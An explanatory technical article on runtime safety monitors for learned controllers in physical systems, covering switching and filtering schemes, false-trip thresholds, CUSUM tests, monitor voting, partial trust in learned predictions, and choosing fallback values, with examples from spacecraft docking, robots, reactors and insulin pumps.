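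Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where the voltage from solar panels had to stay within 3 percent of its target. To see whether the monitor switched to the fallback too early, they used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2 steps. They also trained a neural network that brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the baseline. The monitor never tripped in those comparison runs, so it did not affect the network's performance. When they searched for inputs that would make the network issue an unrecoverable command, the monitor switched in time.

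A reachability calculation works out every state the system could enter. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes one version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds all the states from which some sequence of commands avoids danger. These can include states from which a particular fallback cannot recover. For example, a car 20 m from the wall might be able to swerve, but a fallback that only brakes cannot make it do so.

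The calculation often uses a grid of states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables (*Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021)). At 100 grid points per variable, a car described by two variables needs 10,000 points, and a spacecraft described by six needs a trillion. Engineers therefore usually do the calculation in advance.

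Other versions run on board and project a set of possible states forward from the current one. They can ignore situations that do not currently apply, which should allow later switching. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the computer has to enclose the possible states in a manageable shape at each step. The shape includes some states that the machine could never reach, and these build up until the monitor trips unnecessarily. If the calculation overruns the control period, the monitor has no result.

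**Simulating the fallback.** The monitor can also run the fallback forward in a model, starting from the state that the proposed command would produce. This needs no map of the region, but it proves lasting safety only if the simulation ends in a state where the fallback can hold the machine indefinitely, such as a standstill. The braking car takes three seconds to stop, including the delay. If it switches to the fallback 20 m from the wall, a one-second simulation ends with the car still moving and 5.75 m from the wall, so it misses the crash that follows.

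### Filtering the command

Switching replaces the whole command, even if a small change would have been enough. A safety filter looks for the smallest change that keeps the system safe. If the learned controller asks for $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \;\lVert u - u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0$$

Here $h$ is a control barrier function, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. The constraint lets the system approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and a larger value makes the filter act later and more sharply.

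Suppose the same car has brakes that act at once, so that $h = d - v^2/12$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the constraint limits the acceleration to $6(h-15)/15$. At 33.75 m from the wall, the filter stops the car from speeding up. If the car is still doing 15 m/s at 28.75 m, the filter makes it brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 18.75 m it requires the full 6 m/s². A switching monitor would do nothing until close to 18.75 m and then brake at the full 6 m/s².

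In effect, the filter is an authority limit that tightens near danger. It leaves the learned channel connected, which helps if the channel is slightly wrong but is a drawback if it has failed completely. A filter still needs a fallback because there may be no command that satisfies all its constraints, as when a car must brake for a wall but has a lorry close behind. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports that one method had eight safety violations in trials with a ground robot because its filter had no solution.

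As a compromise, blending gradually gives the fallback a larger share of the command as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out. If one steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands leads straight into it.

### Docking two spacecraft

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) compared switching and filtering on the same task in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. They simulated a 12 kg spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. Its speed limit fell as it got closer, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.2 m/s at contact, and it could not exceed 10 m/s in any direction. The main controller was conventional and did not account for these limits.

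They tried switching and filtering, each with a safe set defined in advance and with a simulated fallback. The simulated fallback steered the spacecraft into a parking orbit, where it could circle the other craft indefinitely without using fuel. All four methods kept the spacecraft within its limits, but their average computing times over 100 simulations differed widely:

| Method | Relative computing time | Behaviour at the speed limit |
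|---|---|---|
| Predefined set, switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Predefined set, filtering | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Simulated fallback, switching | 11.31 | Switched rapidly back and forth |
| Simulated fallback, filtering | 13.33 | Looked the same as the other filter |

Simulating the fallback accounted for most of the extra computing time. With that simulation already running, filtering added only 18 percent. The method that took the least time had an unfair advantage, though, because it also used a simpler fallback that just held the spacecraft at the limit.

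The simulations of the fallback covered only five seconds, although the thrusters would need about two minutes to cancel a speed of 10 m/s. Five seconds was enough because Dunlap and colleagues had calculated that the thrusters could keep the spacecraft within its limits from any permitted state. A task with less spare thrust would need longer simulations and more computing.

They recommended predefined sets where engineers can find them, switching where computing power is limited, and filtering for operational use because it interferes less. Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, partly because filters can make the controls chatter near the boundary. In the docking test, however, a switching method chattered. Both approaches can probably cause chatter, and much depends on the rule for switching back.

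Dunlap and colleagues also suggested combining a filter with a fallback. The filter handles routine corrections, and if it proves insufficient or an operator wants to investigate, the system switches to the fallback and stays there. A last resort, such as pointing the solar panels at the Sun, prevents the loss of the spacecraft.

### Learned controllers on real machines

More recent work has used neural networks to control physical machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small network to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm, and a monitor based on an ellipsoid to determine when a conventional controller should take over. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied it. Calculating the ellipsoid's value took less than half a microsecond.

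They left out the one-step prediction and checked only the present state, so a bad command could in theory have carried the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They accepted this risk because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The problem never occurred in their experiments, though that does not prove it cannot. For a rover in a corridor, they could not write equations for every hazard, so they set limits on its surroundings instead, using zones based on the distance to obstacles.

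A fixed region has to allow for the worst situation the machine might meet. Jäger and colleagues wanted a larger region for a robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Recovery is harder on some bends than others, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated a separate region for each. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses the states common to all the regions that apply, so on a gentle bend it can ignore the restrictions a sharp one would impose.

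They first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation. In 4,000 runs they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 m of its path. On the real robot, driven round circles at 1 m/s with similar faults, it was nowhere near enough:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation on the real robot |
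|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot in the model could recover faster than the real one. This is the same mistake as leaving out the 7.5 m the car travels before its brakes act. Looking further ahead compensates by making the monitor switch earlier. But the researchers found the 15-step lookahead by trial, so the real robot's safety depends more on those trials than on the proof.

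The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, a small part of the 50-millisecond control period. The researchers then let it supervise a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a person. In three runs on an outdoor track with a 12-step lookahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for a second or less. This is encouraging for a learned controller that is usually right, but three runs are weak evidence about rare failures.

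*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes the same arrangement for machines that use large, general-purpose networks. Nobody can verify such a network directly, but Simplex does not require that verification.

### When the guarantee fails

The theorem promises safety with any advanced controller, but only if four assumptions hold.

The model has to be correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant mismatch invalidates the guarantee, and the delivery robot's 11-metre deviation shows how large the effect can be. Designers can include a range of possible behaviour in the model, but the system will then switch earlier.

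The monitor also needs a correct estimate of the state. If the car's distance sensor can be off by 2 m, the monitor has to switch at 28.25 m instead of 26.25 m. Adding a margin like this works only when the size of the error has a known limit, which corrupted measurements may not have. The delivery robot had a similar problem with curvature. It averaged over many points on the path to keep noise from causing false trips, but this could hide a sharp bend and make the region look larger than it was.

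Delays must have a known limit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the fallback and the decision module must run in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash can stop both. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, and treated late output from the network as a reason to switch. This precaution was sensible because the slowest output they measured took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

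Finally, the fallback has to work, and the system has to start in a state from which the fallback can recover. This is the hardest assumption to meet for a channel meant for emergencies. If an aircraft loses part of its tail, the baseline's recoverable region may become much smaller or may no longer contain the present state. A monitor that still uses the old region could leave the channel on too long. A monitor using the true region would switch to the baseline at once, even if only the learned correction was keeping the aircraft in the air.

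## Setting the threshold between false trips and missed faults

The edge of the recoverable region marks the latest safe moment to switch, but most monitors have to act on weaker evidence, such as a reading that is somewhat more likely if the channel is faulty. A monitor with a low threshold switches off many healthy channels, while one with a high threshold leaves some faulty channels on. The best setting depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

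### The cost rule

Suppose a healthy channel is worth $B$ more than the fallback and a faulty one is worth $L$ less, in the same units, such as money or expected injuries. If $p$ is the probability that the channel is faulty, leaving it on gains $(1-p)B - pL$ on average. Switching it off is better when this is negative, which happens when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If $B$ and $L$ are equal, the channel should switch off once a fault is more likely than not. If $L$ is 99 times $B$, it should switch off once the probability of a fault exceeds 1 percent.

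Both amounts depend on how long the trip lasts. If a trip latches the channel off for the rest of a flight, a false trip wastes hours of benefit just after takeoff but almost none just before landing.

Because faults are rare, even a good monitor can have more false trips than correct ones. Suppose the channel is faulty during 1 check in 10,000, and the monitor trips on 99 percent of those checks and 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million checks, it trips on 99 of the 100 made during a fault and about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so about 91 percent of its trips are false.

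Tripping is still worthwhile if $L$ is more than about 10 times $B$, because the monitor wastes the channel's benefit about 10 times for each real fault it catches. $L$ is probably that large for a channel that could crash an aircraft, but it may not be for one that could only waste a little fuel.

Better detection would hardly change the share of trips that are false, because the monitor already catches nearly every fault. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would bring that share down to about half.

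The rule leaves out how people react to false trips. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake people at night. One case cannot show how common this is, but if operators bypass the monitor in the example just 5 percent of the time, missed faults rise from 1 per million checks to about 6. A monitor that caught only 95 percent of faults would miss 5 per million checks, so it would do slightly better if it had so few false trips that people left it on.

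### When the fallback is dangerous too

Suppose that switching to the fallback has a probability $r$ of causing harm $H$, whether or not the channel was faulty. This makes a healthy channel more valuable by $rH$ and a faulty one less costly by the same amount, so the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{B + rH}{B+L}$$

In the example, the probability of a fault after a trip is about 9 percent. If $L$ is 99 times $B$ and the fallback is safe, the threshold is 1 percent, so the monitor should switch the channel off. If the fallback has a 10 percent chance of doing harm equal to $L$, the threshold rises to 10.9 percent, and the monitor should leave the channel on. Once $rH$ reaches $L$, no evidence of a fault can justify switching off.

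The channel can also become more or less useful during operation. A threshold that suits normal flight can be too low in an emergency. The F-15's floating limiter, for example, tripped too readily when the simulated damage was worst.

### From a probability to a reading

A monitor compares a reading with a number, so the designer has to convert the rule into a threshold on the reading. Suppose the reading averages 0 when the channel is healthy and 4 when it is faulty, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1. For normally distributed noise, a reading of $x$ is $e^{4x-8}$ times as likely from a faulty channel as from a healthy one. If $p_0$ is the probability of a fault before the reading, the cost rule says to trip when

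$$x > 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{(1-p_0)\,B}{p_0\,L}$$

When $p_0$ is 1 in 10,000 and $L$ is 100 times $B$, the threshold is 3.15. The monitor then trips on 0.08 percent of healthy readings and catches 80 percent of faults. If $L$ is 1,000 times $B$, the threshold falls to 2.58. The monitor then catches 92 percent of faults, but false trips are six times as common.

The logarithm helps designers who can only guess at $p_0$ and $L$. A tenfold error in either moves this threshold by only 0.58, but that shift changes false trips enough for operators to notice.

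### Adding up evidence over time

A fault that shifts the readings by only one standard deviation is hard to see in a single reading, though it becomes clear over many. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. As *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives it, the sum after reading number $i$ is

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

where $y_i$ is the reading's distance above its normal average, in standard deviations. The designer usually sets $k$ to half the shift that the test should detect quickly. A second sum does the same for downward shifts, and the monitor trips when either sum passes a threshold $h$.

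With $k = 0.5$, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and -0.6 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.2. Readings from a healthy channel lower the sum by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If the channel shifts by one standard deviation, each reading raises the sum by 0.5 on average.

The average number of readings before a false trip is the average run length. For this test, a standard approximation puts it at $e^{h+1.166} - h - 2.166$, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation at $2(h + 0.166)$ readings. For a monitor that takes ten readings a second, this gives:

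| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false trips | Average delay in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 | 47 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 | 2 hours | 2.0 seconds |
| 16 | 33 days | 3.2 seconds |

The delay in detecting a fault grows in proportion to the threshold, but the time between false trips grows exponentially. Making false trips ten times rarer adds about half a second to the delay. This is worthwhile only if the fallback can still recover the machine half a second later.

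For comparison, a monitor that trips on any single reading more than three standard deviations from normal has a false trip every 370 readings on average. It takes 44 readings to catch the same shift, while the cumulative sum with $h = 5$ takes about 10. The single-reading monitor is faster for a sudden shift of four standard deviations, which it catches in just over one reading, compared with two for the cumulative sum. Designers can run both tests together, but this causes some extra false trips.

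Starting the sum partway to the threshold detects a fault sooner if the fault is present from the beginning. The software maker SigmaXL calculates that starting at $h/2$, with $h = 5$, cuts the average delay from 10.38 readings to 6.35, with slightly more false trips. This would suit a newly enabled channel.

The usual theoretical case for the cumulative sum test comes from Gary Lorden. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), no test has the shortest average delay for every possible fault start time. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed fixing the minimum average time between false alarms and then minimising the worst-case average delay. The cumulative sum test is exactly optimal by this standard, but *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the standard pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful possible readings before the fault begins.

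The optimality proof also assumes that the designer knows the distribution of the readings after the fault, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes. If the real shift in the example is half a standard deviation instead of one, the faulty channel's sum no longer increases on average, and with $h = 16$ the average delay rises from about 3 seconds to about 30.

An average interval between false trips can also be misleading, because the waiting times are roughly exponential. With an average of 33 days, the chance of a false trip on any given day is still about 3 percent.

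### Letting several monitors vote

A designer can also combine monitors. In one-of-two voting, the channel goes off if either monitor trips. In two-of-two voting, both have to trip, and in two-of-three voting, any two. If each monitor trips falsely with probability $f$ and misses a fault with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, then:

| Voting | False trip | Missed fault |
|---|---|---|
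| One of two | $2f - f^2$ | $m^2$ |
| Two of two | $f^2$ | $2m - m^2$ |
| Two of three | $3f^2 - 2f^3$ | $3m^2 - 2m^3$ |

One-of-two voting roughly doubles false trips but makes misses very rare, and two-of-two voting does the opposite. Two-of-three voting reduces both errors, which justifies adding a third monitor.

These formulas are too optimistic if one cause can make all the monitors wrong at once, such as a blockage in an air inlet that feeds every sensor. The next table uses the monitor from the base-rate example, with $f$ at 0.1 percent and $m$ at 1 percent. The last two columns assume that a tenth of each monitor's errors come from causes that affect all the monitors.

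| Voting | False trips, independent | Misses, independent | False trips, some shared | Misses, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| Two of two | 0.0001% | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% |
| Two of three | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.12% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, two-of-three voting makes false trips over 300 times rarer than with one monitor, and about 3 percent of trips in the base-rate example would be false. If a tenth of the errors are shared, voting makes false trips only 10 times rarer, and about half of the trips in that example would be false. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not reduce the false trips caused by shared errors, but a monitor that uses a different sensor or method might.

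The cost rule determines which two-monitor arrangement is better. If errors are independent and faults occur in 1 check in 10,000, one-of-two voting is better only if $L$ is more than about 1,000 times $B$.

The designer must also decide how to count a monitor that has stopped working. In a two-of-three system, counting it as a vote to trip leaves a one-of-two system, while counting it as a vote to stay on leaves a two-of-two system. The first choice is fail-closed but causes more false trips.

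### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

A cumulative sum will trip on a healthy channel if it runs for long enough. The monitor that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 instead limits the chance of any false alarm during a whole run. It works by betting that a learned danger score will rise. If the score's certificate is valid, the stake reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the monitor checks or when the run ends. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

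The guarantee applies to each run separately. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per run, 100 runs could produce five on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 runs at 5 percent, the threshold has to rise from 20 to 2,000. A stake that grows by 10 percent a step would then take 80 steps to trip the monitor instead of 32.

Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during a run of $K$ steps. At step $t$ the monitor trips if the stake reaches

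$$\frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}$$

When $a = 1$, the threshold is constant. When $a$ is above 1, it starts high and falls, so a brief disturbance at the start doesn't cause a trip. The false alarm limit of $\alpha$ holds in both cases. When $a$ is below 1, the threshold starts low, which gives earlier warnings but raises the limit to $\alpha a^{1-K}$.

In their robot tests, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers interfered with the arm in 180 runs, either by rotating its commands by 90 degrees or more (in one case also suppressing small movements) or by pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When the monitor tripped, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

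| Threshold during the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 83 (46.1%) | 12 (6.7%) |
| Starts high | 10% | 65 (36.1%) | 12 (6.7%) |
| Constant | 10% | 40 (22.2%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| Starts low | 27% | 19 (10.6%) | 10 (5.6%) |

In the main result, which uses the threshold that starts low, unsafe runs fell from 83 to 19 and two fewer tasks were completed. This result depends on the looser false alarm limit. With a constant threshold and the 10 percent limit, more than twice as many runs stayed unsafe.

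The test also favours tripping. The faults alone would have kept all but 12 of the 180 runs from finishing the task, so there was little to lose by stopping. In all 12, the researchers had pushed the hand with the weaker force, 10 newtons. The arm never left the box in the 30 runs with that fault, but the monitor still stopped 15 of those 30.

The runs without faults are a better test of false trips. The monitor stopped none of the 30, but at 95 percent confidence this rules out only false alarm rates above about 10 percent. A much larger test used a simpler simulated system with a valid certificate. With a constant threshold, the highest false alarm rate from any starting point in that test was 0.9 percent, under the limit of 5 percent.

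In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

An alarm can also be correct but unnecessary, because it means that the certificate no longer fits the data, not necessarily that danger is near. On another simulated system, the researchers added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid but never pushed the system out of its safe region. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of those runs. These are not false alarms under the guarantee, but an operator would probably consider all of them false.

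Stopping the arm did not help complete the tasks. When the researchers corrected its commands using data from a few extra runs, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the box only once.

### Trusting the channel partly

A switch sets $s$ to 0 or 1. Another option is to let it take any value in between, as a trust level $\lambda$:

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{learned}}$$

Researchers judge such schemes by two limits on the competitive ratio, which is a scheme's loss divided by the lowest loss possible with knowledge of the future. Consistency is the limit when the learned part is right, and robustness is the limit that holds however wrong the learned part is.

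*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works through a standard example in which a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and has a forecast of how many days the season will allow. One rule is to buy on day 50 if the forecast is for at least 100 days, and otherwise to wait until day 200. The skier then pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is correct, and at most 3 times however wrong it is, so the rule is called 1.5-consistent and 3-robust. Ignoring the forecast and buying on day 100 limits the cost to twice the lowest possible, so the skier who uses the forecast accepts a higher worst-case cost in return for a better guarantee when the forecast is correct.

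*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to machines that follow linear equations, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error and the effort. The baseline reacts only to the present state. The learned part predicts future disturbances, such as bends in the path a robot must follow, and the correction prepares for them.

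Under a threshold policy, the controller relies fully on the predictions at first and adds up their errors as the true disturbances become known. When the total reaches a set threshold, it stops using the predictions permanently. With a suitable threshold, this policy is perfectly consistent and, over a long run, almost as robust as any controller without predictions can be.

The policy is close to optimal on paper, but the threshold in its proof is so small that almost any error trips it. A predictor that is usually slightly wrong is therefore switched off almost at once, and its benefit is lost. The policy still meets both definitions because they cover only perfect predictions and the worst possible ones, while real predictions are usually somewhere in between.

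Their alternative, $\lambda$-confident control, keeps using the predictions at a fixed trust level. Its competitive ratio is at most

$$1 + 2\lVert H\rVert \min\left\{\frac{\lambda^2\varepsilon}{\text{OPT}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C},\;\; \frac{1}{C} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\overline{W}}{\text{OPT}}\right\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the total prediction error, $\overline{W}$ is the size of the predictions and OPT is the lowest possible cost, while $\lVert H\rVert$ and $C$ depend on the machine. In the first expression, the $\lambda^2$ term is the loss from trusting wrong predictions and the $(1-\lambda)^2$ term is the loss from ignoring good ones. The second expression doesn't contain the prediction error, so it limits the damage from predictions of bounded size, however wrong they are.

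Suppose the constants are such that $2\lVert H\rVert/C = 1$. The first expression then gives these limits:

| Prediction error, $C\varepsilon/\text{OPT}$ | Full trust | Half trust | No trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.25 | 2 |

In the middle row, a trust level of 0.5 gives a better limit than switching the channel fully on or fully off. The best trust level is $1/(1 + C\varepsilon/\text{OPT})$, which is 0.5 in that row and 0.2 in the last, but the designer has to know the prediction error in advance to choose it.

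### Learning how much to trust

The 2021 paper also has a version that sets $\lambda$ at every step to the value that would have worked best so far. Its guarantee gets weaker when the disturbances or predictions vary a lot. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removes that weakness for linear machines and extends the approach to nonlinear ones with limits on their state and commands.

If the predictions look $k$ steps ahead, the controller has to wait $k$ steps to find out how good they were. It then adjusts the trust level from $k$ steps earlier in the direction that would have reduced the error, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Part of the cost limit depends on

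$$\frac{E_1 E_2}{E_1 + E_2}$$

where $E_1$ is the total error of the learned predictions and $E_2$ that of the standard values the controller would otherwise use. This is always less than the smaller of the two. If $E_2$ is 9, an excellent predictor with an error of 1 gives 0.9, and a terrible one with an error of 100 gives 8.3. There is also a cost for learning $\lambda$, but it grows more slowly than the length of the run. For linear machines, Li proved that no method can improve on the result by more than a constant factor.

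In one simulation, a robot followed a looping path for 200 steps, and during the middle third an attacker corrupted the predictions on two of every five steps. The controller's trust level fell almost to zero, and its total cost was the lowest of the four controllers tested. A controller that kept relying on the predictions became unstable. The predictions extended five steps ahead, so the adaptive controller could not adjust to the first corrupted one until five steps after acting on it. A sudden fault can cause damage during that delay.

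The method also requires that the correct value eventually be known. Zhao and colleagues point out that adjusting trust during operation requires a quantity that can be measured soon enough, as well as a separate proof. A predicted disturbance meets the first condition because the actual disturbance can be measured soon afterwards. But many learned channels output a command directly, and nobody finds out afterwards what the best command would have been. Li leaves that case to future work.

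### Two sound controllers, one unstable blend

Partial trust can be more dangerous than either full trust or none. For example, suppose a machine has two errors, $x$ and $y$. Under one controller, the next $x$ is $4y$ and the next $y$ is 0. Under the other, the next $x$ is 0 and the next $y$ is $4x$. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. An equal blend of the two makes the next $x$ equal to $2y$ and the next $y$ equal to $2x$, so errors of 1 and 1 both double at every step.

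This can happen in many systems. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that, in a broad class of linear systems with at least two variables, for almost any linear controller there is another, stabilising controller such that a given blend of the two is unstable. The 2021 scheme avoids the problem because its predictions do not depend on the machine's state, so changing $\lambda$ does not alter the feedback loop. A neural network that reacts to the state does not have this protection.

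One remedy is to start with full trust in the network and only ever reduce it, by at least a fixed amount per step, until the machine reaches its target or the trust level reaches zero. This keeps the machine stable if its behaviour is close enough to the linear model behind the baseline. In a test on electric car charging, the network was trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. When people began working from home and charging at different times, the combined controller earned an average reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the network alone. On pre-pandemic data, the two did equally well.

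### Why a good cost ratio does not make a system safe

A competitive ratio limits the total cost of a run but not the error at any one step, so a controller can stay within its ratio and still crash. Suppose the cost is the sum of squared distances from a path, in metres, and the lowest possible total is 100. A controller with a ratio of 1.2 may add up to 20 to that total. It could spread the 20 over a thousand steps, with a small deviation at each, or add it all in one step by straying about 4.5 metres. In the second case, it would hit a wall 2 metres from the path.

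Many of these ratios also limit only the expected cost. The allowed cost is highest when conditions are worst, because the best possible cost is also high then.

Li's 2025 work protects against breaking hard limits through a separate assumption that every permitted state has a command that keeps the machine within its limits under every disturbance the designer has allowed for. The controller may choose only such commands. Together, these conditions serve the same purpose as a recoverable region. A designer can therefore vary the trust level to improve performance inside that region, but still needs a filter or switch at its edge.

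## Choosing the value the channel falls back to

After a trip the machine still needs a command, and the designer has to choose it in advance. A poor choice raises $rH$, the harm that the cost rule attaches to switching off. There are five common kinds of default:

| Default | What must be true for it to be safe | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral value | The baseline can cope alone in the present conditions | As long as those conditions last |
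| Last good value | The value was right, and the right value changes slowly | Until the change uses up the system's tolerance |
| Preset schedule | The need follows a pattern, and someone keeps the schedule up to date | Until the need departs from the pattern |
| Conservative bound | One direction of error does much less harm than the other | Until the lesser harm builds up |
| Simpler model's estimate | The model's inputs still work and do not share the fault | Until the model's errors add up to too much |

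The usual choice is the neutral value, but the receiving software must also treat it as neutral. That did not happen during a Cloudflare outage in 2025, when some servers gave all the web traffic they handled a bot score of zero and customers' rules blocked people as bots.

For the last good value, the safe time is easy to estimate. If the system tolerates an error of $e$, the held value was wrong by at most $e_0$, and the right value changes by at most $r$ a minute, the value stays safe for

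$$T = \frac{e - e_0}{r}$$

If a furnace tolerates a 10 percent error in its fuel flow, the held value is accurate to 2 percent, and the flow it needs changes by at most 0.4 percent a minute, the furnace can run on the held value for 20 minutes before the error could exceed the tolerance.

If the monitor takes three seconds to detect a fault, the value from one second before the trip is probably bad, so the software has to go back further. The software can hold a correction for a worn motor for a long time, but not one that damps an oscillation, because the held value depends on where the oscillation was when the software recorded it.

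A simpler model can replace a lost measurement if it draws on different instruments. Pilots who lose their airspeed readings, for example, set a pitch angle and engine power known to give a safe speed. This works until icing or damage changes the relation between power and speed.

### Valves that spring open and valves that spring shut

Process plants have long used conservative bounds. In a typical control valve, compressed air pushes against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring moves the valve fully open or fully closed, depending on which the engineer chose when ordering it.

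A furnace's fuel valve usually springs shut when it fails, because fuel that keeps flowing after the flame has gone out can explode. The cooling-water valve on a reactor that produces heat usually springs open. Too much cooling may spoil a batch, but too little lets the reaction heat up, run faster and produce still more heat. Engineers call the first valve fail-closed and the second fail-open, based on what happens to the flow. For a learned channel, the term "fail-closed" covers both arrangements.

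The right default also depends on which part has failed. Suppose a learned channel adjusts the cooling valve around the position the baseline calculates from the reactor's temperature. If the channel's program crashes, the neutral value is a good default. If the thermometer fails, the baseline is using the same bad reading, so the valve should open fully.

Sometimes the fallback value that protects against one hazard makes another worse. Reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, which cooled the reactor without pumps by passing its steam through pipes in a tank of water. A break in those pipes would have released radioactive steam, so a detection circuit signaled the isolation valves to close if it detected a break. The circuit also sent this signal if it lost power. On 11 March 2011, the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment and the circuit lost power, so it sent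 the closing signal when the reactor needed cooling. The signal was only part of the reason that cooling stopped. Operators had closed one valve a few minutes earlier, and it is uncertain how far the others moved before they lost power too.

Closing was the right response to a broken pipe, but in a blackout it cut off needed cooling. When hazards call for different responses, the designer should ask how likely each one is when the signal is lost, which can differ greatly from how likely it is in general. If 99 of every 100 lost signals come from power failures and one comes from a broken pipe, closing makes sense only if an unstopped leak would do more than 99 times as much harm as lost cooling.

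A valve that holds its last position postpones the choice, but it needs trapped air or a brake, and trapped air leaks. Other remedies are giving the detection circuit a separate power supply or containing the pipes so that a leak does less harm.

### Too much insulin or too little

Insulin pumps can also cause harm in two opposite ways, so neither extreme is safe for long. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A pump gives them a small background dose all day, called basal insulin, and they add larger doses, called boluses, at meals. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause unconsciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also kill. Ketoacidosis usually takes hours to develop, whereas severe low blood glucose can come on faster.

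In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the basal dose. Omnipod's user guide describes two layers of adjustment in the Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin. The slower layer learns an hourly rate from the person's total insulin use and updates it whenever the user fits a new pump unit. The faster layer predicts glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the dose every five minutes. The user also stores a manual basal programme as the baseline.

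Suppose a person needs 1 unit an hour, and each extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Glucose stands at 200, well above a target of 110, so the algorithm is giving 3 units an hour when the sensor stops. The table shows the level that glucose would reach once the insulin delivered so far had taken full effect, ignoring food:

| Time since the last reading | Holding 3 units an hour | No insulin | 1 unit an hour |
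|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 167 | 217 | 200 |
| 54 minutes | 110 | 245 | 200 |
| 90 minutes | 50 | 275 | 200 |
| 4 hours | Not survivable | 400 | 200 |

The held dose works as intended for almost an hour and then becomes dangerous. If the reading of 200 was wrong and the true level was 110, the held dose would take glucose below 70, the bottom of the usual target range, after 24 minutes. The ordinary basal rate leaves glucose too high but steady, and the user can measure it with a finger-prick meter and correct it.

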